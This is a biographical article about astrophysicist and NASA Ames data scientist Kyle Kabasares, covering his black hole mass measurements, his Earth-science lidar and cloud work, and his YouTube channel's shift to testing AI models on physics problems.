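# Kyle Kabasares: astrophysicist, NASA Ames data scientist and YouTube tester of AI on physics

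## Education and career, from UC Merced to NASA Ames

Kyle Kabasares is a physicist and data scientist from San Francisco. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, by measuring the masses of supermassive black holes, which sit at the centers of galaxies and have from about a million to more than a billion times the mass of the Sun. He then moved into Earth science at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. Most people who know of him know him from YouTube. In September 2024 he had o1-preview and o1-mini rebuild the code from his doctorate. They were the first models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had trained to reason at length before answering. A year later, Kabasares wrote that two of his videos had "profoundly changed the direction of my YouTube channel".

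### Merced, and a summer on air pollution

Kabasares studied physics and applied mathematics at the University of California, Merced. He graduated in 2017 with a BS in physics and received the physics department's award for an outstanding undergraduate. The dates of this and his later degrees come from NASA's undated biography of him, *Kyle Kabasares*.

He spent the summer before his final year in NASA's Student Airborne Research Program (SARP), which gives undergraduates eight weeks of work on a real measurement campaign. They help run the instruments aboard a research aircraft, according to NASA's *Student Airborne Research Program (SARP)*. The 2016 class had thirty-two students. *Students Experience Airborne Science over California* (Heck, Lafond and Tribby, 2016) reports that they flew on June 17 and 18 on a DC-8 that had just returned from an air-quality campaign in South Korea. They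 designed their own research projects from the data. In one ambitious project from the following year's class, a student estimated the total emissions of Los Angeles International Airport from measurements that the program's aircraft had made during aborted landings there, according to a summary in Bay Area Environmental Research Institute's *SARP 2017 Projects*.

Kabasares worked on drought and air pollution in California. The scripts behind his figures are still online in *NASA SARP 2016*, under the account name kylekaba. Three years later, the work led to an Earth-science journal article, which made him a published author in the field well before he had a doctorate.

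*Observing Severe Drought Influences on Ozone Air Pollution in California* (Demetillo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) examines how drought affects ground-level ozone. This ozone is not emitted directly but forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which come largely from engines, and reactive organic gases such as isoprene, which many trees give off. Plants also remove ozone by taking it in through their leaf pores, which they tend to keep shut in dry conditions. A drought can therefore weaken a source of ozone and a sink for it at the same time, and measuring the ozone concentration alone cannot separate the two effects.

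So the team treated them separately. They used data from before, during and after the 2011 to 2015 drought in Fresno and Bakersfield, two cities with bad ozone near the Sierra Nevada foothills. Isoprene hardly changed at first, then fell by more than half in the worst years, 2014 and 2015. Its recovery afterwards varied by place. The drought's effect varied with temperature even after the team accounted for the loss of leaves. Laboratory studies had shown this, but nobody had yet observed it outdoors across a whole landscape.

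With less organic gas to react during the drought, ozone production fell by about 20% and became more "NOx-suppressed", which means that adding NOx slows production by using up the short-lived radicals that would otherwise attack the organic gases. This matters to regulators because a modest cut in NOx in such air can increase ozone production. Ozone removal also fell, by about 15% in the most severe period of the drought, which fits earlier observations of plants taking up less ozone. The two changes have opposite effects on the ozone concentration.

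A later national study gives some support to this picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Variation of Surface O3 Responses to Drought*, compared fifteen years of ozone readings with the weekly categories of the US Drought Monitor. Nationally, summer ozone rose by 1.47 parts per billion for each step up in drought. It rose by 2.24 in the Southeast but fell by only 0.06 in California. The California result is roughly what one would expect if the losses on both sides nearly cancel there, although a statewide average can hide much local variation and does not alone establish the mechanism.

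Kabasares is seventh of the paper's ten authors, so the finding is better described as other people's work that he contributed to. Still, the paper shows that his later job was a smaller change than it seems.

### Irvine

By the time the ozone paper came out, he was already in astrophysics. He received his master's in physics at Irvine in 2019 and his PhD in June 2023, with a dissertation on black hole masses. In 2019 he also received an honorable mention in the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship competition. Of the five publications NASA lists for him, the ozone paper is the only one outside astronomy.

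His GitHub profile, kylekaba, includes some of his other work as a graduate student. It has teaching notebooks from Irvine's observational astronomy course, for which he was the graduate teaching assistant, and material from a summer project he supervised in 2020 for Cal-Bridge, a program that prepares California undergraduates for doctoral study. It also has a small side project that he describes as a way to get experience with web scraping and machine learning, which he later did professionally.

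### Who employs a "NASA scientist"

Kabasares works at NASA Ames but is employed by the Bay Area Environmental Research Institute (BAERI), a nonprofit that conducts research in Earth and space science and hires people to do that research at Ames. For example, BAERI advertised for staff for the center's Earth Science Division in a recruitment notice titled *Data Scientist*.

The legal link between the two is a cooperative agreement running from October 2023 to September 2028. Under it, BAERI, California State University Monterey Bay and San José State University carry out Earth-science projects with the division. BAERI's *Annual Performance Report for NASA* (2025) covers 48 project areas and groups participants by employer, with Kabasares under BAERI. The projects include SARP, which he attended as a student seven years before his doctorate.

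Within Ames, Kabasares belongs to the NASA Earth eXchange (NEX), which is both a platform and the team that runs it. The platform dates from 2011 and puts NASA's satellite data, climate projections and analysis tools on a supercomputer, so that researchers can work on them in one place. In the 2025 report, the team has twelve members from BAERI, five from NASA, four from Monterey Bay and one postdoctoral fellow. A NASA employee, Ian Brosnan, leads it, but Kabasares's employment through the nonprofit BAERI is typical for a scientist in the group. NASA's biography lists him as a research scientist with NEX, affiliated with BAERI, and the American Astronomical Society's directory lists him under both BAERI and Ames.

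### Clouds

According to NASA, Kabasares applies machine learning to satellite and airborne data to track long-term changes in California's terrain, and he also studies how clouds affect the quantities that scientists derive from satellite images.

Clouds matter because researchers use the light that reaches a satellite to calculate properties of the ground, such as its temperature or how green the vegetation is. If the software misses a cloud, the calculated value describes the cloud, and if it mistakes clear views for cloudy ones, it discards good data. NEX often works with geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and take a picture about every ten minutes. The team estimates that these get 50 to 100 times as many chances of a clear view as satellites in low orbit, but the advantage depends on knowing which views are clear.

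The software the team had been using marked too many pixels as cloudy, especially in the tropics, which left gaps in the resulting maps. The Bay Area Environmental Research Institute describes two attempts to improve on it. One is a new algorithm that uses the rapid sequence of images to classify every pixel as clear, cloud or shadow. It drops the old "partly cloudy" category, which was ambiguous for later stages of processing. The other is a U-Net, a type of neural network that assigns a class to each pixel of an image. The team trained it on 1,000 labeled images and achieved an accuracy above 90%.

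That accuracy figure partly measures agreement with faulty labels, which came from the older cloud maps and included their mistakes, such as snow marked as cloud. The network also processed each image separately, without using the ten-minute sequence that is the main advantage of geostationary satellites. The team acknowledged both problems and planned to work on them.

The report credits the team as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much of this work is Kabasares's own. He was fourth of six authors on a talk about the cloud maps at the American Geophysical Union's December 2024 meeting, the main annual gathering of Earth scientists.

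### Terrain

His part in the terrain work is clearer, because he was lead author of a talk at the same meeting on an open-source workflow for processing data from the 3D Elevation Program. In this program, the US Geological Survey uses lidar to measure elevation across the country. A lidar instrument on an aircraft fires laser pulses at the ground and times their return, which gives the distance to whatever each pulse hit. The raw data are a cloud of millions of points, each with a position and a height. A workflow like the one Kabasares presented turns those points into maps that a forester or a city planner can use.

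A map he made of San Francisco in May 2025 shows the central step. From the same points one computes two surfaces. The first follows the tops of things, such as roofs and the crowns of trees. The second follows the bare ground, and uses only the points where a pulse got all the way down. Subtract the second from the first and what remains is the height of the object standing there:

height of object = surface elevation − ground elevation

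If a roof is 95 meters above sea level and the ground below it is at 80 meters, the building is 15 meters tall. Subtracting the ground elevation is essential in a city as hilly as San Francisco, because the roof of a hilltop cottage can be higher above sea level than the roof of a downtown office block.

The method's weak point is the ground estimate, because no pulse reaches the soil under a building. The software has to estimate the terrain there from surrounding points, and on a steep street any error in that estimate becomes an error in the building's height. The subtraction also cannot distinguish a 15-meter tree from a 15-meter house. Another of the December 2024 talks combined lidar with aerial photographs to separate trees from buildings. Its lead author was Akash Awasthi, then at the University of Texas, and Kabasares was the second of five authors.

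Those three talks make up most of his documented output in Earth science since his doctorate. His name does not appear in the list of papers the NEX team published in the same reporting year.

The team's lidar work did feed into a larger project, the Wildfire, Ecosystem Resilience, and Risk Assessment Initiative (WERK), which NEX began for the State of California in March 2025. BAERI's report lists Kabasares among the participants. The project is to map land cover, individual trees, buildings, and disturbances such as fires across the whole state, and everything should be available by 2028, according to NASA's *Wildfire, Ecosystem Resilience, & Risk Assessment Initiative (WERK)*. Its first big release came on December 12, 2025. According to California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *California Unveils First-ever Statewide LiDAR Maps* (2025), the project had processed more than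 100 million acres of lidar data into a single consistent picture of the state's vegetation, at resolutions of 10 and 30 meters, with finer maps to follow.

These maps use the same source and the same subtraction. NASA (2026) published a set at one-meter resolution for the area of the Eaton fire in Los Angeles. It takes its points from the 3D Elevation Program and includes a ground model, a surface model and a map of canopy height. Kabasares had presented a workflow for this kind of data a year earlier, so it is plausible that some of his work was used. However, the state's announcement credits agencies and no individual scientists, so the link is unconfirmed.

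### Leaving astronomy, and where he is now

In a spring 2025 post, Kabasares told his followers that he was no longer an active researcher on black holes. He summarized two new papers by former colleagues, one of which reported a new measurement of a black hole of 3 billion solar masses, and admitted that such progress "makes me miss the field just a little bit". He did not say in the post why he had left.

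The last dated record of Kabasares's position is from 2025. BAERI submitted the report that lists him under both NEX and WERK in August of that year and amended its cover page in November. Around the same time, Kabasares still gave BAERI at Ames as his workplace in his channel description, and attributed a month without videos to a heavier workload there. He is not listed on NASA's *Meet the WERK Team*. That page is undated, but it must postdate the project's first months, because it has Awasthi in charge of mapping buildings, a job for which the team was still recruiting when BAERI wrote its report. Kabasares may have moved to other NEX work, of which there is plenty, or he may have left.

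## How he measured the masses of black holes

A supermassive black hole's gravity dominates only a tiny region at the center of its galaxy, yet its mass is correlated with properties of the whole galaxy. Black holes tend to be heavier where the galaxy's central bulge of stars is brighter or more massive, and where the stars' speeds are more spread out. Many astronomers conclude that galaxies and their black holes grow together. They also use these relations to estimate black hole masses that they can't measure directly. But the relations are based on only about a hundred measured masses. For the most luminous early-type galaxies (the elliptical and lenticular kind that Kabasares studied), the estimates from brightness and stellar speeds can differ tenfold.

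Measuring a black hole's mass directly requires tracking something that orbits close to it. Stars are always available, but they orbit in every direction, so the model has to get the galaxy's three-dimensional shape, its dark matter and its mix of orbits right. Hot, ionized gas can form a disk, but it is often turbulent and does not always move in circles. Cold molecular gas moves much more regularly, and in some galaxies it settles into a thin, steadily rotating disk around the galaxy's center. Boizelle, Walsh and colleagues note in *Black Hole Mass Measurements of Radio Galaxies NGC 315 and NGC 4261* (2020) that about one in ten luminous early-type galaxies has a round disk of dust, which often comes with such gas. Astronomers usually trace the gas through its carbon monoxide, which emits radio waves that the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA) in Chile can map in fine detail.

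### From orbits to a mass

Gas on a circular orbit of radius r moves at a speed v that depends on the mass M inside the orbit:

v² = GM/r

Here G is the gravitational constant, and M includes the black hole, the stars and the gas. Each adds its own share to v², so Kabasares, Barth and colleagues (2022), in *Black Hole Mass Measurements of Early-Type Galaxies NGC 1380 and NGC 6861*, wrote the speed as

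v² = GM(black hole)/r + Υ × v²(stars) + v²(gas)

The factor Υ is the mass-to-light ratio, which converts starlight into stellar mass. The black hole's term grows toward the center, so a heavy black hole should show up as a rise in speed there. The team left out dark matter because stars far outweigh it at these distances.

Gas-dynamical modeling starts from a data cube, a stack of images of the same patch of sky, one for each gas velocity. The signal from approaching gas reaches us at a slightly higher frequency and the signal from receding gas at a lower one, so sorting the signal by frequency also sorts it by velocity. The 2022 paper's main example is NGC 1380, a lenticular galaxy about 56 million light-years away. For that galaxy, the team used velocity steps of 10 kilometers per second.

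The mass of the stars has to be inferred from their light. The team fitted a near-infrared Hubble image, in which dust blocks less light than in a visible one, with a sum of Gaussians (smooth, bell-shaped patches) of different widths and flattenings. They needed thirteen for NGC 1380. By assuming that the galaxy is a flattened spheroid with a known tilt, they could convert each flat patch into a three-dimensional distribution of light, then multiply by the mass-to-light ratio Υ to get the mass.

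Dust in the gas disk complicates this by hiding some of the stars. The team treated the dust as a thin screen through the middle of the galaxy that dims only the light from behind it. Dust also reddens light, so comparing Hubble images at two wavelengths helps show how much dust there is, but the same color can mean a little dust or a lot. This is because once the screen blocks all the light from behind, only unreddened light from in front remains, and the color returns to normal. In NGC 1380, assuming a little dust corrected the light too weakly, and assuming a lot corrected it too strongly. The team therefore built four models of the galaxy. One ignored the dustiest pixels, and the others assumed that the disk blocked a quarter, half or three quarters of the light from behind it.

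With these masses, the program computes the orbital speed throughout a thin disk, tilts the disk, and keeps only the motion along our line of sight, because the frequency shift measures only that motion. Speeds change quickly near the center, so the program splits each ALMA pixel into a three-by-three grid. At each point, it creates a bell-shaped emission line centered on the local velocity, widened for turbulence and scaled to the observed brightness of the carbon monoxide.

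It then blurs every image in the model by ALMA's beam, which sets the smallest detail the telescope can resolve. This makes the comparison fair, because the real telescope also blurs together fast and slow gas near the center. The result is an artificial data cube that the team can compare directly with the real one.

The fit adjusts at least nine quantities: the black hole's mass, Υ, the two coordinates of the disk's center, its tilt, its orientation on the sky, the turbulence, the galaxy's redshift and an overall brightness factor. A standard routine, the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, searches for the values that minimize

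χ² = sum of (data − model)² / noise²

Neighboring ALMA pixels share much of their noise, so the team first averaged them in blocks about the size of the beam. For NGC 1380 this left 61 blocks in each of 62 velocity steps, or 3,782 data points. These cover only the inner half of the disk. Farther out, the gas's motion depends mostly on the mass of the stars, and a slightly wrong stellar model could produce a very precise but wrong black hole mass.

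Kabasares wrote his program in Python, adapting one in another language that his co-authors Aaron Barth and Benjamin Boizelle had described and used. The 2022 version added a noise estimate that varies across each image as well as with frequency. He later asked o1 to rebuild the program.

### NGC 1380: a barely resolved black hole

The best fit for NGC 1380 gives a black hole of 147 million solar masses. How far to trust that number depends on the black hole's sphere of influence, the region in which its gravity outweighs that of the galaxy's stars. The radius of this region is roughly GM/σ², where σ is the spread of the stars' speeds, here 215 kilometers per second. With G at 0.0043 in units of parsecs, solar masses and kilometers per second (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years), this gives

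r = 0.0043 × 147,000,000 / 215² ≈ 14 parsecs

At the galaxy's distance, one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) spans 81.9 parsecs, so the radius is 0.17 arcseconds on the sky. ALMA's beam measured 0.24 by 0.18 arcseconds, so the telescope could barely resolve the region where the black hole's gravity has the most effect.

Most of the data come from farther out, where the black hole is a small part of the total. Suppose gas circles at 300 kilometers per second, 100 parsecs from the center. The mass inside its orbit is then about 2.1 billion solar masses, of which the black hole makes up 7%. An error of only 5% in the rest would amount to nearly 100 million solar masses, or two thirds of the black hole. This is why the model of the galaxy dominates the uncertainty, and dust is the hardest part of that model to get right:

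| Light assumed lost from behind the disk | Black hole mass (million solar masses) | χ² per degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| None; dustiest pixels ignored | 185 | 1.544 |
| A quarter | 147 | 1.525 |
| Half | 127 | 1.545 |
| Three quarters | 102 | 1.563 |

The more hidden starlight a model restores to the center, the more of the mass there it assigns to stars and the less to the black hole. The team preferred the quarter-loss model partly because it fits best, but only by a small margin. A good fit has a χ² per degree of freedom of about 1, and all four models are much further from that value than from one another.

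Some of the central light may have come from hot material around the black hole rather than from stars. When the team removed the innermost Gaussian to test this, the black hole's mass rose to 204 million solar masses, an increase almost exactly equal to the stellar mass they had removed. They could hardly distinguish the black hole's mass from that of the central stars with the data they had. The final range is 102 to 204 million solar masses, an uncertainty of about 40%.

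Random noise contributes very little to the uncertainty in the mass. The team added artificial noise to the best model 150 times, refitting it each time, and the mass varied by only 1.4%. The total uncertainty was almost thirty times as large. Fitting the whole disk raised the mass by 11%, and leaving out the gas's own gravity lowered it by 3%.

Even with a 40% uncertainty, the measurement clearly favors the lower of two predictions for the mass of this galaxy's black hole. The relation between black hole mass and the bulge's brightness predicts 140 to 200 million solar masses, while the relation with stellar speeds predicts 370 to 480 million.

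### NGC 6861: a hole in the gas

The black hole in NGC 6861 is much heavier, and ALMA's beam was fine enough to resolve its sphere of influence, but there is no detectable carbon monoxide within it. The disk has a central hole about one arcsecond in radius, so even the innermost gas orbits at about three times the radius of the sphere of influence.

Measurements of that gas constrain the total mass inside the hole in the gas fairly well, at 7.5 to 8.7 billion solar masses, but not how much of it belongs to the black hole and how much to the stars. That depends on how one estimates the missing starlight across the dusty ring. Kabasares and colleagues tried two standard formulas for the brightness of early-type galaxies. One gave a black hole of 1.13 billion solar masses and the other 2.89 billion, and the fits were almost equally good. The noise test gave an error of only about 40 million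 solar masses in each case.

They therefore reported a range of 1 to 3 billion solar masses instead of a single value. An earlier measurement from the motions of stars, 2.0 ± 0.2 billion, falls within that range, but the range is too wide for this to be a demanding test. The evidence that there is a black hole is stronger. Even when the team assumed that dust blocked all the light from behind the disk, the fit required a central object of about 100 million solar masses.

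### Eight galaxies in the dissertation

Kabasares's dissertation, *Black Holes and Revelations* (2023), applies the method to eight galaxies. Five of the black holes had no previous mass measurement, and the measurements of the other three provide checks on earlier results.

| Galaxy | Black hole mass (million solar masses) | First measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| NGC 1380 | 102–204 | Yes |
| NGC 4786 | 370–640 | Yes |
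| NGC 5193 | 130–290 | Yes |
| NGC 5838 | 1–1,940 | Yes |
| ESO 208-G21 | 230 | Yes |
| NGC 3245 | 90–140 | No |
| NGC 4435 | 50–80 | No |
| NGC 6861 | 1,130–2,890 | No |

The result for NGC 5838 is better read as an upper limit of about 2 billion solar masses than as a measurement. The top of its range is almost two thousand times the bottom, enough to span nearly all supermassive black hole masses. The other results are more informative, but most are still less precise than the best ALMA measurements, which have uncertainties of 10% or less. In his dissertation, Kabasares attributes the limits on precision to dust, recent star formation, weakly active nuclei, insufficient resolution and missing gas near the black hole.

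### The 2024 paper

After Kabasares moved to NASA Ames, he and Jonathan Cohn, an astronomer at Dartmouth College, jointly led a paper on two of these galaxies. In *Gas-dynamical Mass Measurements of the Supermassive Black Holes*, Kabasares, Cohn and colleagues (2024) measured the black hole in NGC 4786 at 500 million solar masses, with a systematic error of about 130 million either way. They measured the one in NGC 5193 at 140 million, with an error of 150 million upward and 10 million downward.

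Neither galaxy shows the central rise in speed that would reveal a black hole. The beam was 0.31 arcseconds wide, while the black hole's sphere of influence had a radius of 0.24 to 0.30 arcseconds in NGC 4786 and only 0.05 to 0.12 in NGC 5193. The observers had planned for heavier black holes, which have larger spheres of influence. They had relied on the relation between black hole mass and stellar speeds, which predicts 1.5 billion solar masses for NGC 4786, three times what the team found.

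The team handled dust better than in the NGC 1380 work, which had tried round numbers for the lost light. This time they estimated the loss from the color at each galaxy's center, getting about 20% of the light from behind the disk in NGC 4786 and 15% in NGC 5193. They compared this correction with leaving out the dusty pixels and with not correcting for dust at all. In NGC 5193, leaving out the dusty pixels doubled the black hole's estimated mass to 290 million solar masses.

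The paper also tests whether each galaxy's model needs a black hole. Setting the black hole's mass to zero made the fits much worse, raising χ² per degree of freedom from 1.42 to 1.97 in NGC 4786 and from 2.10 to 2.98 in NGC 5193. The NGC 4786 model also needed more stellar mass for the galaxy's brightness than ordinary stellar populations should have. The test used only the dust-corrected galaxy models, but the presence of a central mass is still much better established than its exact value.

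In NGC 4786, the measurement depended on the map of the gas's brightness as well as on the dust. A different map raised the estimated mass of the black hole by 21%, changed the disk's tilt by more than ten degrees, and produced a better fit than the model the team adopted. Even the best model of the dusty starlight is not enough to determine the mass precisely when the gas is faint at the center and the telescope's beam covers much of the disk.

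Kabasares and colleagues urged other ALMA teams to include the dust correction in their error estimates. Several earlier studies had only masked the dusty pixels. The advice may matter more than either mass measurement because it applies to any dusty galaxy whose black hole ALMA cannot fully resolve.

### A disagreement with the stars

These tests vary the assumptions of a single method, so they cannot reveal an error common to every version of it. A better check is to measure the same black hole's mass with a completely different method, which is possible in the giant radio galaxy NGC 315.

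Boizelle and colleagues, with Kabasares as the last of nine authors, used the galaxy's gas to measure the black hole's mass at 2.08 billion solar masses, with a systematic error of +0.32 or −0.14 billion. Pilawa, Liepold and colleagues (2025), in *The MASSIVE Survey. XX. A Triaxial Stellar Dynamical Measurement*, used the galaxy's stars and found 3.0 ± 0.3 billion. This is probably the 3-billion-solar-mass measurement Kabasares told his followers about that spring.

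The stellar method fits the spread of the stars' velocities at about 300 positions across NGC 315. For each of some 15,000 candidate models of the galaxy, the program followed about 450,000 stellar orbits and searched for the mixture that best reproduced the spectra. The models allowed three unequal axes, which matters because the galaxy turned out to be elongated, more like a rugby ball than a flattened sphere.

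Correcting for the different distances the two teams assumed to the galaxy slightly widens their disagreement. Pilawa and colleagues placed the galaxy a little nearer than the gas team had, and a gas-based mass is proportional to the assumed distance, so the gas value falls to 1.96 billion solar masses. The black hole mass measured from stars is about one and a half times as large, and the difference is roughly two and a half times the combined error.

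Dust is the obvious possible explanation. When the gas team switched from its uncorrected starlight model to the one with the strongest dust correction, its estimate of the black hole's mass fell by about 18%. The same switch changed the stellar estimate by no more than 3%. Pilawa and colleagues suggest that the stellar estimate changed less because their data extend to 30 arcseconds from the center and so depend less on the light in the middle, while the gas reaches only about one arcsecond.

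They also found a flaw in two of the corrected starlight models, including the one behind the gas team's preferred mass. The narrowest Gaussian in each was about as small as Hubble's blur, and converting it to three dimensions produced an artificial spike of stars at the center. Those extra stars leave less mass to attribute to the black hole.

This explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Without a dust correction, and so without the spike, the gas team's fit gave 2.39 billion solar masses, or about 2.25 billion at the nearer distance, which is still well below 3.0 billion. The stellar fit also gives the stars more mass for their light, so the two results differ in more than how they divide a fixed mass between the stars and the black hole.

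The gas team had warned that its error estimate was provisional, because even its best model did not formally fit the data, and it expected sharper ALMA observations to help. Nguyen, Boizelle and colleagues have since studied the galaxy again as a benchmark for comparing methods, in *ALMA CO(2–1) Gas Dynamics in NGC 315* (2026).

Because one galaxy cannot show which method is at fault, Pilawa and colleagues compared all seven galaxies in which astronomers had measured the black hole's mass using both carbon monoxide gas and stellar orbits, including Kabasares's NGC 6861. The gas measurements gave clearly lower masses in NGC 315, NGC 524 and NGC 1332, but a much higher one in NGC 4751, and the two methods agreed closely in NGC 3258. The team found no statistically significant bias either way, but seven galaxies are too few to rule out a moderate one. The typical scatter between the methods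 was about a factor of two.

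## The YouTube channel and its audience

Kabasares filmed much of his doctorate. His channel has videos about his candidacy exam, the acceptance of his first paper as lead author (on NGC 1380 and NGC 6861), and his dissertation defense. Few people watched them, but the channel drew large audiences first with two short trigonometry proofs and later with videos about AI.

### A graduate student's channel

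Kabasares wrote in 2025 that he had made videos on and off since 2008, at first on older channels. According to NASA, he created his present channel in graduate school. The exact date is uncertain, but the channel was probably running by the autumn of 2019. He finished college in 2017, and his second numbered graduate-school vlog covers his first day of "19th grade", which is the third year of a doctorate after twelve years of school and four of college.

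At about the same time, Kabasares was recording a podcast, *Highly Variable*, in which he talked about research and teaching but also about chess, baseball and basketball. In December 2019 he celebrated his first win in the video game Fortnite and wondered about making gaming videos for YouTube again. By August 2020 he was explaining why he had been podcasting less and how making content related to his main career goals. He released fewer episodes after that but kept making videos.

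Some of the early videos are derivations that physics students have to work through, such as Newton's second law in polar coordinates, the motion of a pendulum whose support moves, or the conservation of angular momentum. In others, he toured his shelves of textbooks, compared undergraduate books with graduate ones, and showed the calculus book that Richard Feynman learned from. When the pandemic closed the campus, he filmed his days in quarantine, including one spent operating a telescope from home.

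One of the derivations explains a number that astronomers use constantly. They usually describe a telescope's blur by its full width at half of its peak brightness. If the blur is a Gaussian with spread σ, its brightness falls to half at a distance of σ√(2 ln 2) from the center, so

full width at half maximum = 2σ√(2 ln 2) ≈ 2.3548σ

This is the usual way to state the size of ALMA's beam, which mattered a lot in his black hole measurements. The video had about 9,300 views by June 2025, many for such a narrow subject.

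The comedy is mostly about academic life. Some sketches are about what physics professors say and what they mean, studying with an engineering major, and telling people that you study astrophysics rather than astronomy. The most popular sketch, "If ESPN Covered Mathematicians", covers mathematicians the way the American sports network covers athletes.

He also gave career advice, much of it drawn from his own setbacks. He made videos about failing the Advanced Placement physics exam in high school, rejection in academia, and the stigma of leaving a doctoral program with only a master's degree. For students choosing a supervisor, he went through eight questions he had asked potential advisors. His most-watched advice for graduates is "Why Physics Majors Can't Get Hired (Easily)", with about 22,800 views. In another video, he described his move from physics to data science and named networking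 in the title as the main lesson.

### Many viewers, few followers

The channel's most-viewed video is a proof that sin² + cos² = 1. It had 118,282 views according to the statistics site Let's Play Index, whose figures for the channel date from June 2025 or earlier. A proof that tan² + 1 = sec² is third, with 87,749.

Both facts take only a few lines to prove. In a right triangle with short sides a and b and long side c, the sine of one angle is a/c and its cosine is b/c. Pythagoras's theorem makes a² + b² equal to c², so

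sin² + cos² = (a² + b²)/c² = 1

Dividing every term by cos² gives the second identity. Nearly every trigonometry student learns both identities, so the potential audience is far larger than for a vlog about a physics doctorate.

But a student who looks up a proof has no particular reason to come back. An older list of his most-liked videos, also on Let's Play Index, supports this explanation:

| Video | Likes in the older list | Views by June 2025 | Likes per 100 views |
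|---|---|---|---|
| "If ESPN Covered Mathematicians" | 1,796 | 34,434 | 5.2 |
| Undergraduate and graduate textbooks compared | 1,549 | 42,150 | 3.7 |
| Proof that tan² + 1 = sec² | 953 | 87,749 | 1.1 |
| Proof that sin² + cos² = 1 | 1,212 | 118,282 | 1.0 |

The like counts are older than the view counts, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. Still, the sketch drew about five times as many likes per view as either proof, and the dates alone can't easily explain so large a difference. Many people watched the proofs and left. Fewer came for the jokes and textbook comparisons, but they liked what they found.

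Kabasares made videos to mark 2,000 and then 3,000 subscribers, and NASA's biography of him put the total at over 4,000. The biography mentions his doctorate, so it dates from June 2023 or later. It is probably from before September 2024, since it describes a channel about physics, mathematics, astronomy and student life and does not mention AI. When it was written, he was already in YouTube's Partner Program, which lets creators earn money from their videos. The following was respectable for a graduate student's hobby but small for a channel with such a widely watched proof.

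### September 2024

Kabasares then asked o1 to rebuild the code from his doctorate. The video had 107,209 views by June 2025, at most nine months after he posted it, and only the video on the sine and cosine proof had more.

He followed it with dozens more about AI. Judging by their titles, 68 of the channel's hundred most-viewed videos concern AI, leaving out his three reactions to the 2024 Nobel Prizes. The AI videos are spread unevenly through the list:

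| Rank by views | AI videos | Other videos | Views of AI videos | Views of other videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 228,000 | 305,000 |
| 11–20 | 8 | 2 | 119,000 | 34,000 |
| 21–50 | 13 | 17 | 104,000 | 113,000 |
| 51–100 | 42 | 8 | 125,000 | 28,000 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 576,000 | 480,000 |

AI videos make up two thirds of the total but only 55% of the views, mainly because the two proofs have 206,000 views between them. Without the proofs and the o1 code video, the AI videos have about 469,000 views and the others about 274,000. Most of the other videos had also been collecting views for years, while nearly all the AI videos are about products released in or after September 2024. Kabasares had deleted several of his AI tests, which may otherwise have added to the count.

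This is partly because he made so many AI videos, and a count of titles cannot separate what he chose to make from what people wanted to watch. The bottom half of the table is more informative. A video needed only 2,191 views to make the top hundred, and AI videos fill 42 of the last 50 places, many of them livestreams or quick reactions to the week's news. The older list has his hundred most-liked videos from about five years, none of them about AI, and 74 of those had fewer than 2,191 views. So a routine AI video was reaching more people than most of his better physics videos had.

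Three other videos about o1 passed 30,000 views, but two later AI videos drew fewer. In February 2025, he compared two "deep research" tools, which search the web and write a report, by asking them about his own PhD topic. That video had about 22,600 views. His first session with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released that April, had 4,100. Both videos had less time to gather views before the June figures, but the drop is steep enough to suggest that some of the novelty had worn off.

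Not all of these videos are physics tests. He got ChatGPT's voice mode to sing with him and to speak Cebuano, his grandmother's Filipino language, and he had two copies of it role-play with each other. He tried several models on a mathematics problem from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Around May 2025, he told followers that he had used nearly the same prompts to make five chatbots bad-mouth the chief executives of the companies that made them, and asked if his followers wanted to see how. The mix of physics problems and jokes is much like that of his old channel, with AI models added.

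### DevDay and a podcast

The new audience brought Kabasares invitations and events, which he later called "the opportunities that came with it". Within weeks of the code video, he attended DevDay 2024, OpenAI's conference for software developers, and made three videos about it. His video of a fireside chat with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, got nearly 12,000 views, and his vlog of the day got 3,280. He went again in October 2025, posted photographs and promised another vlog. Between the two conferences, he attended an event held by Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, and asked in the title of his video about it whether anyone else felt "AI burnout".

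Julia McCoy and Jeff Joyce interviewed Kabasares in *EP 30* of their podcast *Humanity Unchained* on October 9, 2024, less than a month after o1's release. They talked about his work at NASA, his doctorate and the viral video, but spent about 20 of the 41 minutes on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The conversation covered the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the use of AI in health care and to lighten human labor.

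In their summary, McCoy and Joyce describe Kabasares as hopeful about future technology, but they do not attribute to him a date for AGI or a definition of it. Such hope is compatible with almost any view on when AGI will arrive. He also gave the interview just after a new model had impressed him and made him much better known, so it is not the best guide to his later views.

### Back to teaching?

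In about March 2025, Kabasares told followers that he had been meaning to return to educational videos on physics and mathematics. He imagined a series of 10 to 20 videos, each about half an hour long, that would cover one subject in depth. His model was Andrej Karpathy's *Neural Networks: Zero to Hero*, which explains how to build neural networks from the beginning. He could not choose a topic, so he asked his followers to vote.

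That post had 24 likes when someone copied the page in December 2025. At about the same time, he hinted in a one-line post at tests of an AI agent called Manus, and that post had 60. Likes are a poor measure of interest in a poll, where people can vote instead, but the difference suggests why it was hard to go back. Many of his followers had come for AI. His long post about two new black hole papers got 50 likes, though, so they were not hostile to physics.

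He was more open about his doubts in a post from about October 2025, which marked a year since the two videos that had changed the channel. He called them "my silly little experiments with AI" and said he had never expected so many viewers. He wrote that AI was here to stay, but that he found himself "wondering if my voice in this space even really matters". He said he was not a full-time AI researcher and struggled to keep up with new technology.

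Keeping up with new AI models for the channel was hard alongside a full-time job. Earlier that year, while moving apartments, he had joked that nothing important would happen in AI during the week he was busy. A test of a new model draws the most interest in the days after the model's release, when he might be at work. A good explanation of angular momentum can wait until the weekend and will still be useful in ten years, which is an argument for the series he had in mind, even if each episode drew fewer viewers at first.

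His doubts about his own expertise are reasonable, but they apply more to his videos about when AGI will arrive or what a company's latest announcement means than to those in which he tests models on physics. Knowing how to measure a black hole's mass gives him no special authority on AGI or company news, but it helps him judge whether a model has solved a problem in his own field, which few full-time AI researchers could do as well.

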